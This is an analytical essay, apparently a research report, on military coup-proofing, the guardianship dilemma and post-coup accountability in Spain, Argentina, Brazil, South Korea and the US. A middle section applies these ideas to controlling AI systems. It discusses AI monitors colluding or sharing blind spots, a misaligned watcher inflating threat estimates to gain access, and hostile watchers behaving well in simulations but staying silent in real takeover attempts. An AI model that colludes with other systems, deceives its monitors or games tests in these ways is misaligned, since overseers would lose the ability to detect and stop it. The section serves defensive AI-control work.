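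The Strategy Bridge reports that De Bruin could not rule out the alternative explanation that leaders create new forces when they already face a higher risk of a coup. Kyzym's result makes this more of a concern. If leaders counterbalance after failed coups, and countries with recent coups tend to have more, the earlier attempt could lead to both a new force and a new attempt without one causing the other.

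The kind of force also seems to matter. New popular militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, but new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin's case studies fit this pattern only in part. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba set up paramilitary police and kept power. Modibo Keita of Mali built a militia and lost power in a coup, but Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, who had created a presidential guard, was also overthrown in one. Four cases are too few to settle the question, and an effect that is not statistically significant may still exist.

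*Coup-Proofing and Civil War* (Sudduth 2016) reviews other researchers' conflicting findings on the effects of counterbalancing. Powell (2012) found that both coup attempts and successes became less likely as paramilitary forces grew relative to the army, but that the number of separate military organizations made no difference. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) found that attempts were least common at moderate levels of counterbalancing, and that counterbalancing was unrelated to success. Gutmann, who worked on the study by Gassebner and colleagues, writes in a review of De Bruin's book that his own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He wanted to see how the results for success change with different measures. Until somebody makes that comparison, the claim that counterbalancing defeats coups depends heavily on how De Bruin identifies forces that could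 resist one.

De Bruin also found that coup attempts were more likely to escalate into civil war when a counterweight existed, though few attempts do so either way. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but its 1965 coup led to a civil war. This danger is hard to separate from the benefit, because a guard that can defeat a coup by fighting can also start a longer fight.

### An invented example

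Suppose a country has a 10 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so the yearly risk of a successful coup is 5 per cent. The leader then creates a new force, which reduces an attempt's chance of success to 35 per cent but raises the yearly chance of an attempt to 15 per cent. The yearly risk of a successful coup rises slightly, to 15 per cent of 35 per cent, or 5.25 per cent. The new force would have lowered the risk if the chance of an attempt had stayed below about 14.3 per cent.

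Failed attempts would nearly double, from 5 to 9.75 per cent a year. If the share of attempts that lead to civil war also rose from 2 to 6 per cent, the yearly risk of civil war would rise from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent. The population could therefore be much worse off under an arrangement that barely changes the leader's own risk.

The result changes if the extra attempts occur only in the first year. The risk of a successful coup falls to 3.5 per cent in each later year, and the risk over ten years is about 31 per cent, compared with 40 per cent without the new force. A leader who unsettles the army every year by creating another force would face a risk of 5.25 per cent a year, or about 42 per cent over the decade. On these figures, a leader who counterbalances should create one new force and then leave the arrangement alone.

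### The cost in war

Measures that make it hard for officers to organize a coup can also make it hard to organize a battle. Units that never train together cannot easily coordinate, and commanders who change posts every few months do not get to know their troops. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, adds that counterbalancing takes resources away from the regular army.

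Sudduth reports that Pilster and Böhmelt studied battles between 1965 and 1999 and found that the more an attacker had coup-proofed compared with the defender, the more soldiers it lost for each defender killed. Talmadge and others have used Iraq under Saddam Hussein as a case study. Hussein promoted officers mainly for political loyalty, restricted training and communication among commanders, and had an intelligence service watch his own forces. His army could rarely carry out complex operations against Iran in the 1980s or in the Gulf War of 1991. Libya's army, which Gaddafi had weakened in similar ways, fought badly in Chad.

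Some leaders make up for a weak army by finding allies or developing weapons of mass destruction, according to work by Brown and colleagues that Sudduth also reviews. These measures may protect a regime from foreign enemies, but they do not make its army better at fighting.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, dispute the idea that rulers must choose between loyal officers and competent ones. They argue that Hussein wanted both and wrongly assumed that good party members would be good commanders. When the war with Iran exposed the mistake, he replaced many of these commanders with better officers from the same privileged groups, and the army improved. Of the 27 men in the Iraqi high command in 1987 or 1988, 19 kept their posts or were promoted after the war. This suggests he did not generally get rid of his generals once he no longer needed them. But the case also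 fits the usual view, because Hussein may have tolerated competent commanders only after nearly losing a war.

### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. This is the guardianship dilemma, and it seems to imply that rulers are in most danger from their own soldiers when a serious outside threat forces them to build up the army. McMahon and Slantchev argue that this reasoning ignores the fact that a general who seizes power also inherits the threat.

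In their model, a general with military resources *m* defeats an opponent with resources *n* with probability

*P*(*m*, *n*) = θ*m* / (θ*m* + *n*),

where θ is his competence. The ruler's own defences have resources of 1, and the outside threat has size *T*. Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, serving the present ruler is worth *b*, and attempting a coup costs him *c*. In either position he gets nothing if the threat then defeats him. He therefore stays loyal when

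[*P*(*m*, 1) − *b*] × *P*(*m*, *T*) ≤ *c*.

A general with θ = 1, *m* = 4, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.2 has a 0.8 chance of overthrowing the ruler, so the term in square brackets is 0.5. If the outside threat has a size of 1, his chance of surviving it is 0.8 and the left side is 0.4, so he attempts a coup. If the threat has a size of 12, his chance of surviving it is 0.25 and the left side is 0.125. He stays loyal because he would probably not keep the office for long if he seized it.

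If the ruler knows how large the threat is, she can give the general enough resources to be useful without making a coup worthwhile. The problem arises when he knows more about the threat than she does. If she underestimates it, the army is loyal but too weak. If she overestimates it, she gives a powerful army to a general who knows that he could seize power and keep it. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the risk of disloyalty comes from this uncertainty rather than from the threat itself. They note that other studies have found fewer coups during wars, when the threat is obvious. Their model does not prove that greater certainty about the threat explains this, since an army at the front also has fewer opportunities to seize the capital.

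### What carries over to AI systems

Obstructing coordination, the weaker mechanism among soldiers, might be even less effective between copies of the same AI model. Copies behave so similarly that each could work out what the other would do by considering what it would do itself. So although a developer can cut the connections between two systems more completely than a ruler can stop two colonels from talking, copies may not need to exchange messages.

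A security force's incentive to resist a coup applies only partly to AI systems. An AI system has no salary or rank to lose, so a watcher needs another reason to report a hostile system. Its developers may have successfully trained it to report. If that training failed, a misaligned watcher might still report the hostile system because the two want different things, much as a security force fights plotters who would disband it. Relying on this second reason is risky, because the security force fights only when the plotters cannot make a believable promise to keep it. AI systems might be better at making such promises, for example if they could inspect each other's code, but nobody has established whether they could.

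An AI watcher only has to alert people who can shut a hostile system down, whereas a presidential guard has to win a fight. A watcher that can only raise an alarm could not start the equivalent of a civil war, and it would be less dangerous if it turned out to be hostile itself. However, people may be slow to react or may not believe the alarm. Developers could let the watcher pause another system for a few minutes until a person decides what to do, which is a much smaller power than being allowed to attack that system or take over its work.

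AI systems may not resent being watched, but a hostile system could still move early if it expects a new watcher to reduce its chances of success. Developers could reduce this risk by putting the watcher in place before the system starts work. Rulers can rarely do the same, because an army usually exists before the force that will counterbalance it. If the system makes a badly prepared attempt anyway, the watchers may catch it, and people would learn that the system was hostile. That knowledge could be valuable, provided the watchers are reliable enough to stop the attempt.

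The guardianship dilemma would be most severe just after a failed AI takeover. People would be frightened and unsure whether hostile copies survived, and they might depend on an AI watcher to estimate the danger. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler takes the greatest risk when she believes the threat is large and her general knows it is small. A misaligned watcher could create that situation by exaggerating the threat to obtain more access. Officials would therefore need a threat estimate from someone who would not benefit from a high one.

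### Why watchers from one family may fail together

Two watchers are much better than one only if they make different mistakes. Two models from the same family may both miss a certain kind of attack because they share blind spots. They may also share a hostile disposition, in which case both might notice an attack and say nothing.

Suppose each watcher in a family misses 20 per cent of takeover attempts. Half of these misses, 10 per cent of all attempts, come from a blind spot the whole family shares. Each watcher misses one in nine of the remaining attempts, independently of the others. A watcher from an unrelated family makes its mistakes independently of all of them.

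| Watchers | Attempts that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| One | 20% |
| Two from the same family | 11.1% |
| Three from the same family | 10.1% |
| Two from one family, and an unrelated one that misses 20% | 2.2% |
| Two from one family, and an unrelated one that misses 40% | 4.4% |

The third watcher from the same family adds almost nothing, because adding more related watchers cannot bring the figure below 10 per cent. An unrelated watcher helps far more, even if it is twice as likely to miss an attempt. A developer that always chose its most accurate monitor, regardless of its origin, could therefore end up with worse protection. Anthropic's repeated runs of a single monitor added so little because they are the extreme case of relatedness.

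Forethought has proposed that armies buy AI from more than one supplier. With two suppliers, anyone who wanted to plant secret loyalties would have to corrupt both. Using different models should also help against dispositions that nobody planted. Subliminal learning occurs mostly between models with the same base, so a watcher built on a different base should be less likely to pick up the watched system's traits this way.

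An AI system from a different company may still not be independent of the system it watches. The company may have adapted the same publicly available base model, or trained its own model on text that the watched system wrote. Even models with separate origins learn from much of the same public writing, so they may share some blind spots. An independent watcher would therefore need a different base model and, as far as possible, different training data and methods. It should also run on separate machines with separate passwords, so that an intruder who controls one system does not automatically control the other. It should report to people outside the team that runs the watched system, for the same reason that a presidential guard does not take orders from the army.

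These arrangements have drawbacks similar to those of coup-proofing. Systems that are barred from communicating cannot easily work together, even on harmless tasks. Each additional supplier gains some access to sensitive machines, which a hostile system could try to exploit. A company might also benefit from false alarms about a competitor's model. Even if every watcher is honest, using several produces more false alarms than using one. If three independent watchers each wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless actions, together they flag almost 3 per cent. Staff who investigate many false alarms may begin to dismiss real ones.

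Developers can partly measure whether two watchers would fail together by running both on the same simulated attacks and counting the attacks that both miss. If each misses 20 out of 100 and their mistakes are independent, both should miss the same attack about four times. If that happens 11 times, a third watcher of the same kind would probably add little protection. This test would find shared blind spots, but it could not rule out that both watchers are hostile, because hostile watchers that recognized the simulation might report every attack in it and stay silent during a real one.

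## Reforming the armed forces by law: Spain after 1981 and later democracies

A government that distrusts its army can put the rebels on trial and then change the rules for every other officer. This takes years, and many officers who sympathized with the plotters keep their posts. Spain is the best-known case. Its army had won a civil war and upheld a dictatorship for almost forty years, yet by about 1990 it no longer threatened elected governments.

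### The seizure of parliament

General Franco died in 1975, and Spain adopted a democratic constitution three years later. On the evening of 23 February 1981, parliament was voting on a new prime minister, Leopoldo Calvo-Sotelo, when Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 Civil Guards, members of a militarized police force, into the chamber. They held the deputies and the cabinet at gunpoint. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets. General Alfonso Armada, a former aide to King Juan Carlos, went to the parliament building and offered to lead a government drawn from the main parties. Tejero wanted a military government and would not let him address the deputies.

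Tejero had already plotted a coup in 1978, when he and another officer planned to stop the transition to democracy while the king was abroad. Two officers who heard the plan reported it. In 1980 a court martial sentenced Tejero to seven months in prison, and he kept his rank.

The plotters of 1981 claimed to act for the king, so other commanders waited to hear from him. He telephoned them during the evening, and shortly after one in the morning he appeared on television in uniform to say he had ordered the armed forces to defend the constitution. As Singh's account of coups would predict, the waiting officers could now expect their colleagues to obey the government. Milans withdrew his tanks, and the coup ended without any deaths when Tejero surrendered around midday.

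Some Spaniards still suspected that the king had been involved. On 25 February 2026 the government released 153 documents about the coup. In one, the plotters say they were wrong to leave the king free, according to Spain in English's *Declassified documents in Spain lift shadow over former king Juan Carlos* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was on their side. The plotters also had good reason to prove that he had approved the coup, but Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026) notes that nobody ever did.

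The papers do implicate the intelligence service, six of whose agents took part in the coup, according to Catalan News' *Declassified documents reveal that 6 intelligence agents were involved in 1981 coup* (2026). Ara's *What do the 23-F papers leave unresolved?* (2026) lists the government that Armada meant to form as still unclear. The documents make the king's complicity less likely but cannot rule it out, because a private conversation between him and Armada would probably have left no trace in a state archive.

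### Thirty convictions

About 2,000 men had taken part in Madrid and Valencia, but prosecutors charged only 33 people, all but one of them soldiers or Civil Guards. In June 1982 the Supreme Council of Military Justice, a court of senior officers, sentenced Tejero and Milans to 30 years each and Armada to only six, and acquitted eleven defendants. The government appealed to the civilian Supreme Court, which in April 1983 raised Armada's sentence to 30 years, lengthened several others and convicted eight of those acquitted, bringing the total to 30 convictions.

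In Spain, officers who had waited to see who would win mostly kept their commands. The Local cites an estimate that a complete break with the past would have meant removing up to 90 per cent of the military's leaders. Spain chose not to attempt a purge like the one in Turkey after 2016, which dismissed almost half the country's generals and admirals.

The trials did not deter everyone. On 2 October 1982 the authorities arrested officers who had planned a coup for the 27th, the day before a general election. Their plan was more precise than Tejero's and began with the arrest of civilian and military leaders at eight in the morning. In *El fin del «problema militar»*, Navajas Zubeldia (2011) concludes that the failure of 1981 did not prevent further coup plots in the army. In the notes to an earlier article, *«No más golpes de Estado»*, he also mentions a failed plan for an attack in A Coruña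 in 1985 and a colonel accused of conspiracy in 1986.

### What the plotters gained

Many officers saw self-government for the Basque Country, Catalonia and other regions as the start of Spain's break-up. In July 1982 parliament passed a law, the LOAPA, to harmonize and in practice slow the transfer of powers to the regions. Basque and Catalan nationalists considered it a concession to the army. The main parties may have wanted such a law anyway, because the regions were acquiring powers quickly and unevenly. The Constitutional Court struck down much of it in August 1983, so the plotters' gain did not last. Within weeks of the coup attempt, Calvo-Sotelo's government had also sent troops to patrol the French border against ETA, the Basque separatist group.

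Armada and Tejero served less time than they were sentenced to. The press reported in December 1984 that the government was hinting it would grant no more pardons, but it pardoned Armada four years later. Tejero left prison on parole in 1996. Spain was in some ways more careful not to offend its conservative officers than its democratic ones. Officers whom the army had expelled in the 1970s for belonging to a clandestine democratic union had to wait until 1987 for the right to return.

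### Narcís Serra's reforms

The Socialist Party won the election of October 1982, and Felipe González made Narcís Serra, the mayor of Barcelona, his defence minister. The two men had no detailed military policy beyond preventing another coup. According to Navajas Zubeldia, most of the armed forces reacted badly to the result, and some officers said the Socialists had come to destroy them. Serra therefore moved slowly. He kept several of his predecessor's military advisers and avoided officers known for their democratic politics, because he wanted professional support rather than political allies.

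A 1980 law had left two chains of command, one under the joint chiefs of staff and the other under the defence minister. Serra said in a 1986 lecture that under this law the prime minister would have had to direct a war without clear powers over the armed forces. Organic Law 1/1984 put the prime minister and the defence minister above the chiefs and made the chiefs' joint committee an advisory body. It also created a chief of the defence staff.

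The government then changed other rules.

- **Command.** Serra replaced the high command in 1984, 1986 and 1989. He remained minister until 1991, so officers could not hope to outlast him.
- **Pay and size.** In June 1984 pay rose by 15.5 per cent for sergeants and 33.2 per cent for the most senior generals and admirals. Serra then cut the number of officers, partly through early retirement. The rises widened the gap between the two ranks, from about 2.2 times a sergeant's pay to 2.57 times.
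- **Promotion.** A law of 1989 gave merit more weight against seniority, which made it harder for an officer to reach high rank just by waiting.
- **Conscription.** The army and air force had required fifteen months of service and the navy eighteen. Legislation of 1984 began to reduce both to twelve and recognized conscientious objectors.
- **Military justice.** A new military code moved the crime of rebellion to ordinary courts from June 1986. The two verdicts on Armada, six years from officers and 30 from civilian judges, show why this mattered.

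ETA tested this policy by killing soldiers, hoping to provoke the army into intervening. Its victims included General Víctor Lago, who had opposed the 1981 coup. Some officers asked for a military counter-terrorism unit, but the government refused. Navajas Zubeldia thinks giving the army a larger role against ETA would have politicized it further.

The law also limited the government's own power. In December 1981 a hundred officers and sergeants signed a manifesto sympathetic to the men awaiting trial. In 1986 a court ordered the defence ministry to return five of the signatories to their posts, and the ministry appealed. Under Turkey's emergency decrees, the signatories would probably have been dismissed without a hearing.

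### Why the Spanish army accepted civilian control

One explanation is the coup's failure itself. It removed the boldest plotters, showed the rest that the king would not support them and gave every large party a reason to cooperate. When Serra presented his plans to a parliamentary committee in February 1983, the parties agreed that defence was a matter of state, according to Diario 16's *Serra anunció la reforma militar más ambiciosa de los últimos años* (1983). But reform had begun before the coup, when Spain created a defence ministry in 1977, and the plot of October 1982 shows that the failure had not deterred every officer.

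Others credit the election, which gave the Socialists a majority large enough to pass the 1984 law without bargaining with the generals. Julio Busquets, a former officer who became a Socialist deputy, argued that the law was possible because the high command no longer distrusted politicians as it had in 1979. But other testimony that Navajas Zubeldia collected describes mutual distrust that lasted for years. If that is right, the majority mattered more, because it let the government legislate even while the officers distrusted it.

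A third view is that Europe changed the army by giving it a new purpose. The Local calls Spain's 1982 entry into NATO the biggest cause of change. Eduardo Serra (2014), in *La modernización de las Fuerzas Armadas*, credits both NATO membership and the Socialists' reforms with ending military tensions. He worked in the defence ministry under Narcís Serra and later ran it, so he was judging a policy he had helped to carry out.

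NATO membership is not enough to keep soldiers out of politics. Turkey joined in 1952, and its army overthrew governments in 1960 and 1980. Spain had been a member for four months when officers were preparing the coup of October 1982. It stayed outside the alliance's integrated command throughout the 1980s, so few officers could have acquired new habits there before the main reforms. However, one of Serra's advisers recalled that officers who had served abroad, mainly in the navy and air force, were the quickest to accept change. Such contact may have helped the reforms last. Membership of the European Community, which Spain joined in 1986 and which was open only to democracies, may also have helped.

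The timing best supports explaining the reforms by the elected majority and the nine years Serra had to use it. The coup's failure probably made his work easier by discrediting the alternative, but a government still had to pass the laws.

### Argentina's mutinies, 1987–1990

Argentina's government faced a more resentful army, because it was prosecuting officers for their actions during the military rule of 1976 to 1983, when the armed forces murdered thousands of people. Under the elected president Raúl Alfonsín, a civilian court convicted five former junta members in 1985. Prosecutors then turned to serving officers. In December 1986 Congress set a 60-day deadline for new cases, but judges hurried to meet it and charged hundreds.

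Four uprisings followed. The first three were closer to mutinies than coup attempts, because the rebels demanded an end to the trials and a different army chief, not the presidency.

| Rising | How it ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1987, led by Lieutenant Colonel Aldo Rico | Loyal units barely moved; Alfonsín went to the base and talked the rebels into surrender | A new army chief, and a law presuming that most junior and middle-ranking officers had only obeyed orders |
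| January 1988, again led by Rico | Loyal troops surrounded the rebels, who gave up after little fighting | Arrests |
| December 1988, led by Colonel Mohamed Alí Seineldín | Negotiation | Another new army chief and higher pay |
| December 1990, by Seineldín's followers | Loyal troops attacked and won within a day; more than a dozen people died | A life sentence for Seineldín |

Alfonsín denied making a deal in 1987, and since his election campaign he had distinguished between those who gave orders and those who obeyed them. But the law came less than two months after the rising, so officers could easily conclude that rebellion worked. Alfonsín's successor, Carlos Menem, pardoned the rebels in October 1989, and some of them rebelled again fourteen months later.

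Force may have succeeded in December 1990 partly because concessions had isolated the last rebels. The trials had almost stopped by then, so most officers already had what they wanted and little reason to join Seineldín. Menem pardoned the convicted junta leaders a few weeks after defeating him. Concessions alone do not explain the repeated risings, since the government made none at the end of the January 1988 rising and another still followed within the year.

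The tradeoff was that murder and torture went unpunished until Congress annulled the protective laws in 2003 and the Supreme Court struck them down in 2005. The trials then resumed, and no uprising followed. Argentina could hold them safely only after it had changed the army. By the time they resumed, a 1988 law had separated national defence from domestic policing, conscription had ended, and most of the accused had retired.

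### Brazil after 8 January 2023

On 8 January 2023 supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, who had lost Brazil's presidential election, broke into Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Many hoped that the army would step in and remove his successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who had taken office a week earlier. The crowd came from outside the government, but the main case against Bolsonaro concerned a self-coup. Prosecutors said that while he was still president, he had planned to stay in power illegally. The heads of the army and air force testified that they had refused to support him.

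In September 2025 a panel of Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months in prison and convicted several generals and a former head of the navy. Brazil had never before punished senior officers for attempting a coup. Alexandre de Moraes, the justice overseeing the case, was a target of an alleged assassination plot that formed part of it. The defendants also could not appeal to a different court, because the case began in the highest one. The verdict may be right, but both facts gave Bolsonaro's supporters grounds to call it unfair.

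By January 2026 the court had counted 1,399 convictions over the attempted coup and the attacks, according to Lusa's *Brazil* (2026). About 70 per cent of the cases involved lesser charges and ended in either sentences of up to a year or agreements that avoided prosecution.

Bolsonaro's allies wanted an amnesty, but Congress passed a law in December 2025 that only reduces the sentences. Lula vetoed it on the third anniversary of the attacks, and Congress overrode the veto on 30 April 2026 by 318 votes to 144 in the lower house and 49 to 24 in the Senate, as Exame's *Moraes e Toffoli votam favoravelmente à Lei da Dosimetria* (2026) reports. Moraes suspended the law the day after it was promulgated.

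The law stops judges from adding together the sentences for a coup attempt and for violently abolishing democratic rule when both arise from the same events. Judges must instead take the heavier sentence and increase it by between a sixth and a half. A defendant facing eight years for one crime and six for the other would receive between nine years and four months and twelve years, instead of fourteen. People who joined a crowd without leading or financing it can have their sentences cut by one-third to two-thirds. Up to 455 people could benefit, according to JD1 Notícias' *STF começa julgamento da Lei da Dosimetria que pode reduzir pena* (2026).

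O Liberal's *STF* estimates that Bolsonaro's term could fall to about 20 years. His required time in a closed prison could fall from seven years to between two and four, according to The Rio Times (2026). He is serving his sentence at home because of poor health.

The full court began voting on the law on 4 December 2026. Moraes voted to uphold it, arguing that it shortens punishments without abolishing any crime. Alves (2026), in *Lei da Dosimetria tem 4 votos pela validade com limites à redução*, reported four votes in favour that afternoon. Six are needed to uphold the law, and voting is open until 15 December. Even if it is upheld, judges would have to recalculate each sentence separately.

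A presidential pardon nearly made all this moot. Bolsonaro's son Flávio, who had promised to pardon his father, lost the October 2026 election to Lula by 48.2 per cent to 51.8. According to MercoPress' *Lula wins Brazil’s presidency for a fourth time* (2026), he had promised during the campaign to respect the result, and his party will have the largest bloc in both houses. Freitas reports in *Brazil’s Lula completes stunning turnaround to secure election victory* that after the count he said he could not recognize the result and would ask for the election to be annulled. The Supreme Court might have blocked a pardon, since in 2023 it struck down one that Jair Bolsonaro had granted.

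Brazil has relied on its courts more than on reform of the army. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the claim, made by some of Bolsonaro's supporters, that the constitution gives the armed forces power to arbitrate between branches of government. The ruling removed a legal pretext for intervention but, unlike Serra's laws in Spain, it did not change how the country promotes, educates or commands its officers.

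### South Korea after 3 December 2024

President Yoon Suk-yeol's attempted self-coup lasted about six hours before the National Assembly forced him to lift martial law. The Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and his rival Lee Jae-myung won the election that followed in June.

On 19 February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The judge cited the wording of the military decree and Yoon's attempt to arrest political opponents, including the leader of his own party, as evidence that he had meant to paralyse the Assembly for a considerable time. The judge also found that sending armed soldiers to parliament by helicopter was itself an act of insurrection. The former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, received 30 years, and four other military and police officials received between three and 18 years, according to Regan, Seo and Bae (2026) in *Former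 South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence*. Yoon maintains that the opposition was abusing its legislative power and that he only wanted to warn it.

The appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027. The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026) reports that prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty for Yoon and life imprisonment for Kim. Yoon is also appealing a 30-year sentence for ordering drone flights over North Korea, allegedly to create a pretext for martial law.

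Yoon's seven-year prison sentence became final in July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld it for denying cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest, according to Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). The court also ruled that the anti-corruption agency that arrested him had the authority to investigate an insurrection, because it had come across the allegations while investigating abuse of power, according to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*. UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence* reports that in November the Supreme Court upheld his acquittal over testimony he had given under oath.

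Yoon may not serve his full life sentence. Courts sentenced the former military ruler Chun Doo-hwan to death in 1996 for his coup and a massacre of protesters, then reduced the sentence to life, and the president pardoned him in December 1997.

South Korea has also changed some of the rules. In July 2025 the Assembly barred soldiers and police from entering its grounds under martial law without the speaker's permission. Lee appointed the first civilian defence minister in 64 years, and that September he replaced all seven four-star generals. In January 2026 an official panel recommended that the government break up the military counterintelligence command, whose chief was among the accused. These measures are more specific than Spain's and make it harder to repeat the events of 2024, but most depend on whom the next president chooses as minister and generals.

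### Conditions behind the recoveries

The elected government survived in all four countries, but the conditions they shared may not be the reason. Countries that lacked one of these conditions are a better test, though there are few of them.

**Soldiers who will act for the government.** Spain's commanders obeyed the king, and Brazil's army and air force chiefs refused to join Bolsonaro. But during the April 1987 rising in Argentina, the units loyal to Alfonsín barely moved, and he faced two more risings within twenty months. A government in his position may have to make concessions until it has commanders who will carry out its orders.

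The courts in Spain and South Korea distinguished between individuals, acquitting some defendants fully or on some charges and giving others short sentences. Turkish courts convicted people largely for their ties to a movement. Turkey's army has not attempted another coup in the ten years since, so fair trials do not seem necessary to keep soldiers obedient. But Turkey is no longer a democracy by V-Dem's measure, and its courts are weaker than they were.

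Spain, South Korea and Brazil each had a **newly elected government** at the time of the attempt or within two years of it. Gorbachev, who had never won a popular vote, lost his authority to Yeltsin, who had won one. An election helps only if the opposition can win it. Moi's early election in Kenya in 1983, for example, served mainly to remove his critics.

Spain's main parties agreed that the plotters were wrong, and all of them condemned Tejero. Brazil has no such agreement about its own plotters, and the verdicts against them have been in doubt ever since, first in Congress and then in elections. Brazil's elected government is still in office, so the disagreement has so far threatened the plotters' punishment more than the constitution.

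**Enough wealth and peace for reform to take hold.** Burkina Faso did much of what Spain did. After the failed coup of 2015, it dissolved the presidential guard, held a free election and convicted the coup's leaders. But soldiers overthrew the elected president in January 2022, amid anger over heavy losses to jihadist insurgents. Burkina Faso is far poorer than the other four countries, and Londregan and Poole found that poverty makes coups much more likely. ETA killed Spanish soldiers too, but Spain was never losing a war, and Serra had the money to raise officers' pay and retire those he did not need.

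## Keeping accountability in place after January 6, 2021

On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump broke into the US Capitol while Congress was certifying Joe Biden's election victory. Courts convicted more than a thousand people over the next four years. Trump then returned to office and pardoned nearly all of them.

### Whether it was an attempted self-coup

Most research defines a coup attempt as targeting the sitting executive, who on January 6 was Trump himself. Powell (2023), in *Why we don't call January 6 a coup*, adds that researchers did not use the label when Laurent Gbagbo in Côte d'Ivoire and Yahya Jammeh in the Gambia refused to accept election defeats. The Center for Systemic Peace lists January 6 as an attempted coup, but Powell points out that the Center omits these similar cases and says that self-coups are not coup events. In Good Authority's *Was the U.S.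 Capitol riot really a coup?*, Singh accepts that blocking a transfer of power shows the necessary intent, but objects that the attackers were a mob rather than the country's own armed forces.

Neither argument rules out a self-coup. In *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022) argue that Trump attempted one. They note that he pressed Justice Department officials to declare the vote irregular, state officials to reopen their counts and Vice-President Mike Pence to set the results aside. He then told a crowd to march to the Capitol. They also found that a self-coup's success depends on whether the military supports it. In their data, 18 of 21 self-coups in dictatorships succeeded, but only two of seven in presidential democracies did.

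The Cline Center took almost two years to reach its final classification. Two days after the attack, it thought the evidence was unclear on two of its five criteria: whether anyone had organized the attack in advance, and whether the attackers wanted to change who governed or only to disrupt Congress. By the end of the month, it considered both criteria met. Its *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) cites sworn testimony to the House Select Committee and classifies the event as both a coup attempt by dissidents and an attempted self-coup. The center's definition allows civilian perpetrators and a legislature as the target, so the center can accept Powell's facts and still reach a different conclusion.

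Researchers disagree about how many self-coups there have been and what counts as one. Pion-Berlin and colleagues found 31 in an earlier version of the Cline Center's data, and the University of Illinois News Bureau later reported 40. Chin and Wright, in an article that Asia Times republished, count 46 by democratically elected leaders alone. De Bruin, in her essay for *A Coup At the Capitol?* (2022), a forum by Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues, notes that scholars have not settled whether threatening legislators to make them change their votes is enough to count as a self-coup.

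The term "self-coup" fits Trump's wider effort to stay in office better than it fits the riot alone. The term applies only if that effort was illegal. No criminal court has decided whether it was, because Trump, who denies wrongdoing, never stood trial for it. The label also affects the remedy. Powell observes that coup-proofing strengthens the incumbent, which would make a self-coup easier. Safeguards against a self-coup have to constrain a sitting president, who may be able to remove them.

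### Impeachment, disqualification and prosecution

A week after the attack, the House of Representatives impeached Trump for inciting an insurrection. In February 2021 the Senate voted 57 to 43 to convict him, ten votes short of the two-thirds required. After a conviction, the Senate could have barred him from future office by a simple majority vote. Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, voted to acquit because Trump had already left office, and said the courts could still hold him accountable.

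Prosecutors focused first on the people who had entered the Capitol. By the Justice Department's count in January 2025, they had charged about 1,583 people, of whom 1,009 had pleaded guilty and 261 had been found guilty at trial. Judges had sentenced about 1,100, including 667 to time in custody. According to the ABA Journal, the longest sentence was 22 years, for Enrique Tarrio, leader of the far-right Proud Boys, who was convicted of seditious conspiracy.

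In 2024 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had read a federal obstruction law too broadly when charging some January 6 defendants. They had used the law in more than 300 cases, according to Roll Call's *Legal fallout lingers four years after Jan. 6 attack* (2025). Those defendants had a fair complaint about that charge, but they generally faced other charges too.

Opponents also tried to keep Trump off the ballot. The Fourteenth Amendment bars people from office if they swore to support the Constitution and then engaged in insurrection. Only a two-thirds vote of each house of Congress can lift the ban. Colorado's highest court applied it to Trump in December 2023, but the US Supreme Court reversed that decision in March 2024 in *Trump v. Anderson*. The Court held that states cannot enforce the ban against candidates for federal office, and did not decide whether Trump had engaged in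 insurrection. States can still apply the ban to their own offices, as a New Mexico judge did in 2022 to remove Couy Griffin, a county commissioner.

A federal grand jury indicted Trump in August 2023, almost 31 months after the attack. In July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. United States* that former presidents have absolute immunity for their core constitutional powers, at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and none for unofficial acts. The special counsel, Jack Smith, obtained a narrower indictment, but Trump won the November election before any trial. Justice Department policy forbids prosecuting a sitting president, so Smith asked the judge to dismiss the case.

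She dismissed it without prejudice, so prosecutors could in principle bring it again. But the usual five-year limit for federal crimes has since passed, and a future prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the limit was paused while Trump was president. The long delay before the first indictment therefore mattered a lot. In South Korea, by contrast, a court sentenced Yoon within 15 months of his self-coup attempt.

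### Clemency, dismissals and compensation

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump pardoned most of the defendants, commuted the sentences of 14 others, and ordered the Justice Department to drop the pending cases. The Washington Times (2026) reports that he described this as ending a "grave national injustice" and beginning "national reconciliation". Tarrio received a full pardon after serving 34 months. The 14 people whose sentences he commuted belonged to the Proud Boys or the Oath Keepers, another far-right group. They left prison but remained convicted.

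According to *Erasing January 6* (Vance, 2026), the Justice Department asked an appeals court in April 2026 to vacate those convictions too, so that it could dismiss the charges with prejudice, which prevents a new prosecution. The prosecution and the defence now wanted the same result, so nobody in court was defending the juries' verdicts.

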